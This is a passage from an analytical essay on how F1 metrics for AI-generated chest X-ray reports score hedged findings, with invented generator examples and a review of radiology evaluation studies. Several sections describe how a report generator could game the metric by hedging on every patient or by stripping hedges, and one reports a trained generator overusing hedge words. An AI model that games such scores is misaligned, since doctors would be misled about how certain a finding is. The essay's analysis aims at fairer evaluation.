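Atelectasis was the only finding present more often than not when the report hedged, and the margin was small. Most hedged findings of edema and enlarged heart were absent, but F1 still rose. For pleural effusion, the share present was below the threshold and F1 fell slightly. Except for atelectasis, the counts are so small that a few different readings would change the percentages considerably. Across all four findings, though, 69 of 146 hedged findings were present (47%), so "usually there" is too strong a description.

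Consolidation is missing from the table because it was too rare in these studies for either paper to compute an F1. The nearest substitute is the classifier experiment by Irvin and colleagues, in which U-Ones scored lowest of the five approaches on consolidation, though not significantly so.

Irvin and colleagues also suggest why hedges on consolidation might be less reliable than hedges on atelectasis. Radiologists very often write that findings "may represent atelectasis versus consolidation", and the labeler marks both as uncertain. When experts reviewed the images, they often decided that atelectasis was present and consolidation was not. In those cases, uncertain-as-positive scoring produces a true positive for atelectasis and a false positive for consolidation. Irvin and colleagues don't say how many cases went this way, so the share of hedged consolidations that were real is unknown.

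The image labels are also uncertain. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) examined how far the five radiologists behind the CheXpert test labels agreed. All five saw atelectasis in 32 studies, and all five saw none in 200. The majority vote was for atelectasis in 153 studies, so roughly four in five of the "present" labels had at least one dissenter. Many of the report's hedges may concern those borderline images, where one changed vote could change whether a hedge is scored as correct.

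### What the four generators score

The four imaginary report writers show what the rule does to a generator's choices, now that every hedge counts as an assertion:

| Generator | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (hedges where the odds are even) | 28 | 12 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| B (hedges instead of asserting) | 28 | 12 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
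| C (asserts instead of hedging) | 28 | 12 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| D (hedges instead of denying) | 30 | 70 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

A, B and C get the same score. B isn't penalized for writing "possible consolidation" even for the 20 radiographs where consolidation is nearly always present, and a generator could soften every assertion without changing its score. C isn't penalized for over-committing either. If a developer trains a generator on this score alone, the score neither rewards nor penalizes separating strong evidence from weak, so the generator's hedging will probably depend on what it learned elsewhere.

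Unlike the others, D hedges instead of denying consolidation. It misses no consolidation, so its recall is perfect, but 70 of its 100 reports are false positives. Lipton and colleagues also proved that a classifier with no information about individual cases maximises its expected F1 by calling every case positive. A program that did this by writing "possible consolidation" for every patient, without looking at the image, would score 0.46 on this test set, the same as D, even though D picks out 20 radiographs where consolidation is almost certain.

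Whether this rule penalizes such over-hedging depends on how good the generator already is. At an F1 of 0.80, extra hedges raise the score only if more than 40% of them turn out to be real findings. Only 2 of D's 60 extra hedges are real (3%), so they lower the score sharply. But hedging on a group of radiographs with consolidation in 45% of them would raise the score, even though consolidation is more often absent. A weaker generator gains more by replacing denials with hedges. At an F1 of 0.30, the threshold is only 15%.

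Lipton and colleagues contrast F1 with ordinary cost-based decisions, where the threshold for calling something positive depends only on the costs of the two errors. With F1, the threshold depends on how well the generator does on all the other patients. The same hedge about the same radiograph can therefore raise one generator's score and lower another's, which is odd for a rule defended by the cost of missed findings.

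Averaging F1 across findings makes this worse for rare ones. A generator usually has a low F1 on those, so reporting one can raise its score even when the finding is unlikely. Lipton and colleagues warn that a classifier tuned for such an average may predict a rare label very often when it lacks the information needed to recognise that label. If uncertain findings count as positive, a report generator can do the same by calling rare findings "possible".

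### "Pneumothorax cannot be excluded"

Suppose a patient is too ill to stand, and the only radiograph is a blurred one taken in bed. It shows no sign of a pneumothorax, but a small one could be hidden. A careful report would say that pneumothorax cannot be excluded, and the labeler would mark pneumothorax as uncertain.

If the reference label comes from experts who look at the image and find no pneumothorax, a report that hedges about one counts as a false positive, just like a report that asserts one. A report that says "no pneumothorax" counts as a true negative. The rule therefore penalises a generator for pointing out the limits of a poor-quality image.

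The rule can do more harm when it applies to both reports and the radiologist wrote the hedged sentence. The reference then counts as positive for pneumothorax. A candidate that says "no pneumothorax" gets a false negative, which is defensible. But a candidate that describes a large pneumothorax gets a true positive, even though a doctor who believed it might put a chest drain into a patient who didn't need one.

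The argument from what readers do holds up fairly well for a phrase like "impossible to exclude", because it alerts the doctor and a second film is an easy check. But radiologists often use such words when they see no sign of the finding, so it is probably absent in most cases. The "uncertain" label also covers much stronger phrases. Smit and colleagues gave it both to consolidation that was "impossible to exclude" and to patches that "could well reflect" consolidation.

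A scorer could sort hedges by likelihood before counting any as positive. *Ran Score* treats statements of very low likelihood as absent. In *CLEAR*, radiologists judge whether a finding is likely present or likely absent. Those answers count as positive and negative, and the rest are neutral. Either approach would stop "unlikely" from counting as a positive finding. "Cannot be excluded" is harder to classify because it may describe the quality of the film more than the lung.

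### Reporting both mappings

Some recent work uses uncertain-as-positive but also publishes the results of the opposite rule. Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, studied 15,000 chest X-ray examinations. They trained classifiers to predict what CheXbert would find in the eventual report, using the images and the stated reason for the examination. Their main results counted uncertain labels as positive, and they repeated the evaluation with uncertain labels counted as negative. The choice changed the number of positive cases among the 1,349 test studies considerably:

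| Finding | Positive if hedges count | Positive if hedges don't count | Share that are hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 144 | 88 | 39% |
| Enlarged heart | 133 | 99 | 26% |
| Pleural effusion | 66 | 60 | 9% |
| Edema | 45 | 20 | 56% |
| Consolidation | 36 | 30 | 17% |

More than half of the "edema" cases in the main results were reports in which the radiologist had only hedged. Shahid and Iqbal say the two mappings define the target differently and should not be treated as two estimates of one true answer.

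They give results for six models under both mappings, and some of their conclusions hold under both while others are less secure. The six models ranked in the same order by area under the ROC curve. SectionGuard-MI, the model they had designed, ranked fourth by average F1 when hedges counted as positive and first when they didn't. Its score barely changed (0.257 and 0.255), while those of its closest rivals fell. The gaps are small and the second set of results has no confidence intervals, so this is weak evidence about which model is better. But a reader who saw only one mapping wouldn't know that the F1 ranking depended on it.

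The study tested classifiers, not report generators, and took its ground truth from reports, so it can't show which mapping is closer to what the images contain. It does show that trying a second mapping takes little extra work, because the labeler has already produced the four labels and a team scoring generated reports only needs to convert them again.

### A generator trained on label agreement

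The convention matters more when developers use the score as a training reward, because the generator then learns to produce whatever scores well. *UR2-MLLM*, for example, trains its generator partly on label agreement and also measures how often the resulting reports hedge.

In the final stage of training, reinforcement learning, the generator receives four rewards. One is for CheXbert-style agreement with the true findings on the 14 CheXpert labels. The others are for the report's format, consistency between the reasoning and the report, and looking at the relevant part of the image. The paper doesn't state how the agreement reward treats uncertain labels. It lists the same trained CheXbert model that X-iZhang's script loads, but that model outputs all four labels and the surrounding code converts them, so the reward and the script could still treat uncertain labels differently.

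The generator clearly overused common hedges. Radiologists used "appears" 2.03 times per thousand words and "suggestive of" 0.49 times. The generator's rates were 4.34 and 2.17 after fine-tuning on example texts, then 8.11 and 4.74 after reinforcement learning. Those final rates were about four and ten times the radiologists'.

*UR2-MLLM* attributes the habit to fine-tuning. Each rewritten sentence in the training texts had to contain a phrase from a short fixed list of hedges that included "appears" and "suggestive of". Reinforcement learning then amplified what the generator had already learned. *UR2-MLLM* doesn't attribute the habit to the agreement reward or compare different mappings.

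If the reward did count hedges as positive, it would have given the generator no reason to stop hedging. That would fit the results, but so would other explanations. The two rates were lower, at 6.65 and 2.77, when the researchers removed the reward for looking at the right part of the image, so the agreement reward was not the only thing affecting them.

Word counts are also a rough measure of over-hedging, because a sentence like "The heart appears enlarged" contains a hedge word but is close to an assertion, and a labeler may well mark it positive. The researchers asked GPT-4o to rate, from 1 to 5, how appropriately the generator placed its hedges and its confident statements in 50 sample outputs. The average was 2.38 after fine-tuning and 2.56 after reinforcement learning. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra hedges were placed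 less appropriately than the earlier ones.

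## Counting a hedged finding as negative

Under the uncertain-as-negative rule, "possible consolidation" scores the same as "no consolidation", and only a plain assertion counts as reporting the finding. The rule appeals to people who think reports hedge too much. It avoids some odd results of counting hedged findings as positive, but a hedged mention of a real finding scores no higher than missing it.

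### Denial, doubt and silence in one class

Scorers that use this rule usually treat unmentioned findings as negative too. "Positive" then has a class to itself, while "negative", "uncertain" and "not mentioned" share the other. Applied to both reports, the rule works like this:

| Reference report | Candidate asserts | Candidate hedges | Candidate denies or omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts | True positive | False negative | False negative |
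| Hedges | False positive | True negative | True negative |
| Denies or omits | False positive | True negative | True negative |

Counting a hedged finding as negative handles the blurred bedside film better than counting it as positive. A candidate report stating that pneumothorax cannot be excluded no longer gets a false positive when there is no pneumothorax. If the radiologist wrote that sentence and the candidate describes a large pneumothorax, the candidate correctly gets a false positive. The score also stays the same if the labeler marks a hedge as a denial, though it changes if the labeler marks a hedge as an assertion.

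### Should only commitment earn credit?

The argument for counting hedged findings as negative is that a report is useful when it commits to an answer, so only definite statements should earn credit. If hedges earned credit, a system could get it by writing "possible consolidation" about every patient without looking at the images. *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (2026), which builds labels from the text of radiology reports, gives a related reason for keeping hedges out of the positive class: mixing uncertain mentions with definite ones can make the labels noisy.

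The first premise is only partly true, because a committed finding helps a doctor only when it is right. *CheXthought* (2026), a dataset of readers' reasoning about chest X-rays, compares how confident each reasoning text is with whether it agrees with the original report. In 23.0% of the texts the reader was confident but disagreed with the report, and in 22.7% the reader hedged but agreed with it. Confidence was therefore a poor guide to agreement, although agreeing with a report isn't the same as being right. Hedging also varied with image quality and the complexity of the diagnosis, so some hedges probably reflected how hard the case was.

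The second premise is true under uncertain-as-positive, where writing "possible consolidation" for all 100 patients in the invented test set scores 0.46. But leaving out "possible" and asserting consolidation in all 100 also scores 0.46, under either rule. Guessing is unattractive only if wrong guesses are penalized, and uncertain-as-negative removes the penalty for a wrong hedge along with the credit for a right one.

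Even if both premises were true, they would show only that a hedge deserves less credit than an assertion, not that it deserves as little as a denial. Suppose a patient with a fever has consolidation. If the report reads "possible consolidation", the doctor will keep pneumonia under consideration and has a reason to examine the chest again or repeat the film, whereas "no consolidation" would lead the doctor to look for another cause. The rule scores both reports as false negatives, although only the second is false.

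Other labeling schemes keep hedged and negative findings separate. *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* has a strict "no finding" label, which applies only if the report explicitly states that the study is normal and no abnormal condition is marked positive or uncertain.

A scoring method can also penalize over-hedging without treating every hedge as a miss. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) compares a report with an image classifier's scores for nine findings, and counts a hedge as an error only if the classifier scores that finding at 0.6 or higher. Leaving out a high-scoring finding is a separate error, called an omission.

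If the classifier's scores matched the true frequencies in the invented test set, this scheme would flag Generator B's hedges on the 20 radiographs where consolidation is nearly always present and accept A's hedges on the 20 where it is present half the time. It would also accept D's hedges on the 60 where consolidation is rare, so it catches over-hedging only when the finding is very likely present. The scheme also depends on the classifier, which may be wrong about the image.

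### What the four generators score

With every hedge counted as a denial, Generators A, B and C no longer tie:

| Generator | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (hedges where the odds are even) | 18 | 2 | 12 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| B (hedges instead of asserting) | 0 | 0 | 30 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C (asserts instead of hedging) | 28 | 12 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
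| D (hedges instead of denying) | 18 | 2 | 12 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

C ranks first because it asserts consolidation in the 20 radiographs where A hedges. A's developer could raise its score from 0.72 to 0.80 by deleting the word "possible" from every report, but this would not improve detection and would hide from the doctor which findings are uncertain. Under the condition in the previous section, asserting a group of hedged findings raises F1 if the share that are real exceeds half the current F1. That threshold is 36% for A, and half of its hedged findings are real.

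Part of C's lead comes from F1 itself, because asserting a finding can raise the F1 score even when the finding is less than 50% likely. By accuracy, which also counts true negatives, A and C would tie, each with 86 of 100 radiographs right.

B's score of zero is harder to defend. B hedges too often, and a penalty is fair, but the 40 radiographs it hedges on include 28 of the 30 with consolidation. A program that wrote "no consolidation" in every report would also score zero.

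D scores the same as A even though it hedges on all 60 radiographs where A denies consolidation. A generator could write "consolidation cannot be excluded" in every normal study without lowering its score, because F1 ignores true negatives. It could also delete all its hedged sentences without changing its score. Uncertain-as-positive penalizes D's over-hedging but not B's, and uncertain-as-negative does the opposite.

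### When the radiologist hedges too

Those scores use image truth. Most scoring compares the candidate with a radiologist's report, and that can reverse the result. Suppose the reference reports come from a radiologist who writes exactly as A does, asserting consolidation in 20 studies, hedging in 20 and denying it in 60. With the rule applied to both texts, only the 20 asserted cases count as real:

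| Generator | F1 against image truth | F1 against the hedging radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| D | 0.72 | 1.00 |

C drops from first place to third because its 20 assertions where the radiologist hedged now count as false positives, even though the patient has consolidation in 10 of those cases. This result is reasonable if the aim is to stop a generator from claiming more than the radiologist did, which is probably the best use of the convention. But D also gets a perfect score, despite hedging in 60 studies where the radiologist did not.

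*Interactive and Explainable Region-guided Radiology Report Generation* (Tanida, Müller et al., 2023) includes a real example. The radiologist describes opacities at the bases of both lungs as "likely reflecting atelectasis" and adds that a developing infection can't be excluded. The generated report asserts atelectasis and doesn't mention infection. If the labeler marks atelectasis and pneumonia as uncertain in the reference, counting uncertain as negative gives the generated report a false positive for agreeing with the radiologist's most likely explanation, and no penalty for omitting infection. Counting uncertain as positive gives it a true positive for atelectasis and a false negative for pneumonia, the less likely explanation.

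Both rules would score another of their examples the same way. The radiologist reports an effusion on the right and says that a small one on the left "cannot be excluded". The generated report mentions only the right side. The labeler has one label for effusion, and the right-sided effusion makes it positive for both reports, so neither rule detects that the generated report omits the hedged finding.

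### Two earlier papers with opposite rules

Tanida and colleagues describe in an appendix how two of the papers they compared their generator against handled hedged findings in opposite ways. Nicolson, Dowling and Koopman (2022), in *Improving Chest X-Ray Report Generation by Leveraging Warm Starting*, counted only positive labels as positive and grouped negative, uncertain and unmentioned findings together. Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, counted both positive and uncertain labels as positive.

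Tanida and colleagues scored their generator under each rule. Under the Miura rule, with all cases of five findings pooled, its F1 was 0.547. Miura and colleagues' system had scored 0.447 with ordinary training and 0.567 with reinforcement learning. Under the Nicolson rule, with each report scored on 14 findings and the scores averaged over the test set, Tanida and colleagues' generator scored 0.447 and Nicolson and colleagues' system scored 0.384.

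Each comparison sensibly uses one rule for hedges throughout. However, the two sets of scores appear in the same table, and its column headings give the averaging method and the number of findings but not the rule for hedges. A reader comparing 0.547 with 0.447 might attribute the gap to the extra findings alone, although the rule for hedges also differs.

The papers don't always use "negative" the way the labeler does. Miura and colleagues give "underlying consolidation or other pulmonary lesion not excluded" as an example of a negation. If the labeler marked that phrase as uncertain, the paper's scoring rule would count it as positive for consolidation.

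### The same reports under both rules

Hyland, Bannur and colleagues (2023), in *MAIRA-1*, avoided the problem by publishing both sets of scores, because earlier papers had used either rule. MAIRA-1 is a report generator from Microsoft. It is too old to show how well current systems perform, but it shows what changing the rule can do to one set of reports. The scores are percentages, for 2,461 images from the Boston data:

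| Score | Hedges negative | Hedges positive | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, 14 findings | 38.6 | 42.3 | +3.7 |
| Micro-F1, 14 findings | 55.7 | 55.3 | −0.4 |
| Macro-F1, five findings | 47.7 | 51.7 | +4.0 |
| Micro-F1, five findings | 56.0 | 58.8 | +2.8 |

Macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for each finding. Micro-F1 pools the true positives, false positives and false negatives for all findings before calculating one F1, so common findings affect it more.

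Three of the scores rise and one falls slightly. The direction isn't fixed because the switch changes the labels of both the candidate and the reference. As before, let A be the number of findings the candidate asserts and R the number that count as real. Counting hedges as positive adds a hedged findings from the candidate to A and r from the reference to R. It also creates t new true positives, wherever at least one report hedges and the other hedges or asserts. Then:

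F1 before = 2TP / (A + R)

F1 after = (2TP + 2t) / (A + R + a + r)

Counting hedged findings as positive instead of negative adds t true positives, a positive findings in the candidate reports and r in the reference reports. F1 rises if 2t / (a + r) is larger than F1 was before the switch. Suppose the reference hedges on ten findings and the candidate, which never hedges, asserts three of them and omits the rest. Then t = 3, a = 0 and r = 10, so the fraction is 0.6. The switch would raise the score of a generator that had an F1 of 0.5 and lower the score of one that had 0.7.

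This fits the results for the seven models that Hyland and colleagues compared. Counting hedges as positive raised micro-F1 over 14 findings for the five weaker models and lowered it for the two strongest, though no change exceeded one point and the confidence intervals overlapped. The other three scores rose for all seven models.

Pneumonia may also explain why macro-F1 and micro-F1 moved in different directions over 14 findings. With hedges counted as negative, MAIRA-1's F1 for pneumonia was only 18.3, so counting them as positive could raise it, and macro-F1 with it, even if the hedges were poorly matched. The same hedges would raise micro-F1, which pools all findings, only if they scored above 55.7. The effect could be large because radiologists hedge on pneumonia far more often than they assert it. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because the paper breaks down scores by finding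 only under the negative rule.

Comparing scores computed under different rules can also change which system seems better. With hedged findings counted as negative, Med-PaLM M, a Google model, had a micro-F1 of 57.88 over five findings, and MAIRA-1 had 56.0. MAIRA-1 scored 58.8 under the other rule, so anyone who compared that figure with Med-PaLM M's 57.88 would have thought MAIRA-1 was ahead. The two systems' test sets also differed, so even the comparison under the same rule is approximate.

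For the next version, Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024), in *MAIRA-2*, give scores only with hedges negative:

| Score, hedges negative | MAIRA-1 | MAIRA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, 14 findings | 38.6 | 41.6 |
| Micro-F1, 14 findings | 55.7 | 58.1 |
| Macro-F1, five findings | 47.7 | 50.4 |
| Micro-F1, five findings | 56.0 | 59.1 |

MAIRA-2 is ahead on all four, but these results can't show whether it would stay ahead if hedges were counted as positive. They also can't show whether MAIRA-2 describes more findings correctly or just asserts some that MAIRA-1 would have hedged.

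Another result in the same paper has a similar ambiguity. Bannur and colleagues used a language model to split radiologists' reports into sentences with one finding each, then checked whether the reports kept their labels. When hedged findings were counted as negative, the rewritten reports kept 91.2% of the positive atelectasis labels but only 3.4% of the positive pneumonia labels. The rewriting may have softened assertions of pneumonia into hedges or removed them, and the score would be the same either way.

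### What recent papers state

Papers from 2025 and 2026 use different rules, and some don't state one where they define their scores. Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues counted hedges as not positive in their comparison with radiologists' verdicts. Shahid and Iqbal used both rules for their classifiers. *ChestPheNoT* (2026), which tests a labeler, reports a "present-only" F1 and a score that keeps present, absent and uncertain separate. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* defines CheXbert F1 for generated reports without stating a rule, although it states one for testing its label classifier.

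*ReEvalMed* (2025) describes CheXbert F1 as sorting each condition into four categories and then computing a pooled F1, but doesn't explain how the four categories become two. The label-extraction prompt in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* assigns 0 to both absent and unmentioned findings and keeps uncertain findings separate as −1.

Standard software doesn't remove the ambiguity. In *RadEval*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to bring the field's metrics into one open package because scores can vary with implementation choices. They describe CheXbert F1 as comparing the presence or absence of findings, but that doesn't specify how to count hedges. By default, X-iZhang's script, which is filed under the name RadEval, counts hedges as positive and so produces a "CheXbert F1" that isn't comparable with MAIRA-2's.

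Xu and colleagues also compared their metrics with radiologists' counts of clinically significant errors in 624 candidate reports. Reports with higher CheXbert scores had slightly more errors (rank correlation 0.074, confidence interval 0.012 to 0.137). If Xu and colleagues used the script's default, which counts uncertain findings as positive, this is a poor result for that rule. Kontogeorgis and colleagues counted hedged findings as negative and their result was no better, so neither study gives a reason to prefer one rule over the other.

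### Do language models already turn "may" into "is"?

If uncertain-as-negative rewards dropping hedges, it matters whether language models already tend to drop them. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking five language models to paraphrase sentences or simplify them for a patient, without seeing any X-rays. The 800 sentences came from the findings sections of the Boston reports, and half were chosen because they contained a word or phrase that signals how certain the writer is.

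Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged which version sounded more certain, without knowing which was the original. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. In a check with 129 people on 240 pairs of texts, its judgments correlated better with the group's average view than a typical individual's did (0.47 against 0.34). The people often disagreed with one another, so a single judgment about a single sentence is weak evidence.

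Paraphrasing changed the expressed certainty of 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences, depending on the model, and simplifying changed 13% to 27%. Across both tasks, four of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 3 times as often as they lowered it, while Llama 3.3 lowered it more often. Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one pass and 40% after five. Larger models were not consistently better at preserving certainty.

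The effect was much smaller in complete findings sections, where the models changed the certainty of 2% to 5% of the matched sentences. Belem and colleagues validated that part of their method less thoroughly against human judgments, but the difference is still a good reason not to apply the single-sentence rates to whole reports.

The study also can't show how often a system overstates findings when it writes a report from an image. A report generator has to decide from the image how certain to be, whereas a rewriter should preserve the certainty of an existing sentence. A generator may hedge too little or, like the one in *UR2-MLLM*, use hedging words too often.

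Rewriting can still affect generated reports through the training data. Hyland and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the reports that MAIRA-1 learned from, which added 131,558 examples. In the one example they print, the doctor's reason for the X-ray includes a request to rule out infection, and the paraphrase changes this to "Suspected infection". One example can't show how common such changes were, and this one affected the reason for the X-ray, not the findings.

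Rewriting reports after generation could also change the score directly. Suppose a language model turns 6 of the 20 hedges in Generator A's reports into assertions, 3 of which are correct. Under uncertain-as-negative, A's F1 rises from 0.72 to 0.75, although the rewrite adds no new information from the images. Under uncertain-as-positive, A's F1 is 0.80 both before and after the rewrite.

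## Scoring uncertainty as a class of its own

The labeler already has a separate label for hedged findings, so a scorer can keep "uncertain" as a third class. "Possible consolidation" then matches only "possible consolidation", and both "consolidation" and "no consolidation" are mismatches. Hedges no longer have to be counted as positive or negative, but the metric's designers have to decide how serious each kind of mismatch is.

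### Nine cells instead of four

If each report can assert, hedge or deny a finding, the two reports can combine in nine ways. Here is what each combination might mean for a feverish patient whose doctor sees only the candidate report on consolidation:

| Reference report | Candidate asserts | Candidate hedges | Candidate denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts | Agreement: the doctor treats | Undue caution: treatment may wait for another test | Missed finding: the doctor looks for another cause |
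| Hedges | Overcommitment: the doctor may treat on doubtful evidence | Shared doubt: the doctor checks | False reassurance: nobody checks |
| Denies | False alarm: the patient may get needless antibiotics | Needless doubt: the patient may get a needless scan | Agreement: the doctor looks for another cause |

Findings that a report doesn't mention can join the denials or get a row and column of their own.

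Scoring uncertain findings as positive treats a hedged finding the same as an asserted one. The score therefore can't detect when a generated report hedges a finding that the reference report asserts, or asserts one that the reference hedges. If uncertain findings are scored as negative, hedging counts as denial, and the score can't detect when a generated report rules out a finding that the reference hedges, or hedges one that the reference rules out.

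When an expert determines the truth by reading the image, the finding is either present or absent, so the table shrinks to three by two. An individual hedge can't be scored as correct in this table. Generator A's hedges look reasonable only as a group, because half of the radiographs it hedges on show consolidation.

### Scores for three classes

Precision, recall and F1 work for any class. For "uncertain", precision is the share of the candidate's hedges that match a hedge in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's hedges that the candidate reproduces. Suppose again that the reference reports come from a radiologist who writes exactly as Generator A does:

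| Generator | Share of reports that hedge | F1, asserted | F1, hedged | F1, denied | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 40% | 0.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| C | 0% | 0.67 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| D | 80% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

Weighted kappa measures agreement while accounting for how far apart two answers are. Netterström-Wedin, Matthews and Bleakley (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Tests Assessing Ligamentous Injury*, used it to compare grades of ankle injury from a physical examination with grades from a reference test. With linear weights, an answer one step away from the reference gets half credit and an answer two steps away gets none, so B and C both score 0.90 and D scores 0.70. Kappa then corrects for chance agreement, which is higher for B than for C because "possible" is never two steps away from any other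 answer.

B, C and D now all score below A, which neither yes-or-no rule achieved. This is the best argument for a separate class. The weights are still a choice, though. Equal steps penalize changing "no consolidation" to "possible consolidation" as much as changing "possible consolidation" to "consolidation", and a doctor might disagree with that.

The hedging rate is easier to check because it needs no matching between reports. D hedges in 80% of its reports and the radiologist in 20%, so there is clearly a problem with D. But a generator that hedged on 20 radiographs picked at random would match the radiologist's rate even though its hedges would be useless.

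### Three kinds of unclear result

Medical researchers faced unclear test results long before anyone scored generated reports. In *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results* (1987), Simel and colleagues pointed out that investigators either dropped such results or forced them into the wrong cell of a four-cell table. They proposed the six-cell, three-by-two table above and distinguished three kinds of unclear result.

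An uninterpretable result comes from a test that didn't meet minimum standards for adequacy. An intermediate result is stronger evidence of disease than a negative result but weaker than a positive one. An indeterminate result doesn't change the probability of disease.

The last two definitions use the likelihood ratio, which is the share of patients with the disease who get a certain result, divided by the share of patients without the disease who get it. A ratio of 1 means that the result carries no information. For the four generators, the ratios are:

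| Generator | When it asserts | When it hedges | When it denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| B | never asserts | 5.4 | 0.08 |
| C | 5.4 | never hedges | 0.08 |
| D | 21 | 0.41 | never denies |

A's hedges are intermediate results in Simel's sense, and they raise the probability of consolidation from 30% to 50%. D's hedges lower it to 15%. B's hedges have the same likelihood ratio as C's assertions because they cover the same 40 radiographs. The ratios therefore measure how much a reader could learn from a report if they knew how the generator words its findings, but not whether the wording would mislead a reader without that knowledge.

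Some hedges in real radiology reports carry almost no diagnostic information. The indeterminate reports in the Bangkok appendicitis study had a likelihood ratio of 0.83, which is close to 1, so as a group they were also nearly indeterminate in Simel's sense.

Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, divide unclear results into invalid ones, which are uninterpretable or missing, and valid ones, which are intermediate or indeterminate. They would put only the valid ones in the table and report the invalid ones separately. Repeating a failed test may give a clear answer, but repeating a test that gave a valid mid-range result would probably give a similar result.

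The same distinction applies to radiographs. A radiologist can't tell from a blurred bedside film whether there is a small pneumothorax, but might be able to from a better one. A hazy patch on a good film may look just as ambiguous on the next film. A labeler labels both "uncertain", so scoring them differently would require going back to the report text.

Netterström-Wedin and colleagues treated ankle tests that couldn't be done differently from tests that were inconclusive. If pain or swelling prevented the test, they counted the ligament as injured, because a clinician would suspect an injury. If the clinician completed the test but couldn't decide whether the joint was too loose, they counted the ligament as uninjured, because the test requires definite looseness. Both choices are debatable, but each has a clinical reason.

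### Leaving unclear results out

A scorer can also drop hedged findings and calculate accuracy from the rest. Medical researchers often do the same with unclear test results. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, cite a figure of 40% for the share of studies of one type of heart scan that did so. Readers often can't tell what happened to the unclear results. Shinkins and colleagues gathered reviews covering 1,156 studies of diagnostic tests and found that only 35% of the studies reported such results adequately.

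Shinkins and colleagues show the effect with a study of CT scans for bladder cancer, in which 111 valid results (15%) were inconclusive. Of the conclusive results, 99% were correct, but correct results made up only 84% of all valid results. They call the 84% figure "effectiveness" and the share of valid results that were conclusive, here 85%, the "test yield".

They would count the inconclusive scans as positive in this case, because those patients would still need a camera examination of the bladder. Doing so lowers the share of positive results that were correct from 99% to 58%. They think no single method is best and that the analysis should depend on what doctors would do with the result.

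Excluding unclear cases makes a test look better than it is, because those cases tend to be the hard ones. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, warn that exclusion can leave only patients who are obviously ill or obviously well. This is a form of spectrum bias, in which a test looks better or worse because of the mix of patients.

The bias from excluding unclear results isn't always large. In *A systematic review of the clinical effectiveness of 64-slice or higher computed tomography*, Paech and Weston (2011) called exclusion the least preferred method. They pooled studies of coronary CT angiography, a scan that looks for narrowed heart arteries. Adding the studies that had excluded unclear results changed sensitivity (recall) from 98.2% to 98.0% and specificity, the share of healthy patients the scan cleared, from 81.6% to 83.2%.

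### Counting every unclear result as an error

Under the opposite approach, the intention-to-diagnose rule, an unclear result counts as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if the patient doesn't. The EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results*, part of a guideline on reporting diagnostic studies, notes that some call this the "worst-case scenario".

In *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, a thesis based on a 2012 article with Schlattmann and Dewey, Schütz (2013) measured how much the rule matters for coronary CT. Of 120 eligible studies, 26, covering 2,298 patients, gave enough detail to calculate accuracy both with and without the unreadable scans. Counting unreadable scans as errors lowered sensitivity from 98.2% to 92.7% and the area under the ROC curve from 0.99 to 0.93. The likelihood ratio for a positive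 scan fell from 9.1 to 4.4, so a positive result became much weaker evidence of disease. Schütz concluded that the lower figures more realistically reflect what the scan can do in practice.

Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, disagreed. They reanalysed the same 26 studies with a slightly different statistical model, under all four rules:

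| Unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 98.0% | 87.4% | 0.99 |
| Counted as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% | 0.98 |
| Counted as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% | 0.96 |
| Counted as errors | 91.7% | 76.2% | 0.93 |

Counting unreadable scans as errors gives both the low sensitivity of counting them as negative and the low specificity of counting them as positive.

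Ma and colleagues argue that the intention-to-diagnose rule underestimates both sensitivity and specificity. Suppose that among patients with the disease, and separately among those without it, whether a scan is readable is unrelated to what it would have shown. The readable scans in each group are then a fair sample, and leaving out the others gives the right sensitivity and specificity. In their simulations, with 10% of results missing in this way, the rule underestimated each measure by about 12% of its true value.

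The argument holds for a lost sample or a scanner fault, but not for most hedges. A radiologist usually hedges because the evidence is weak or mixed, which would also make a definite answer unreliable.

Generator A, for example, has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97% when its 20 hedged cases are excluded. To keep those figures on all 100 radiographs, it would have to get about 19 of the 20 right, but nothing in its reports distinguishes the 10 with consolidation from the 10 without. If A reported consolidation in all 20, its specificity would fall to 83%, and if it reported consolidation in none of them, its sensitivity would fall to 60%.

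### ChatGPT's undecided answers
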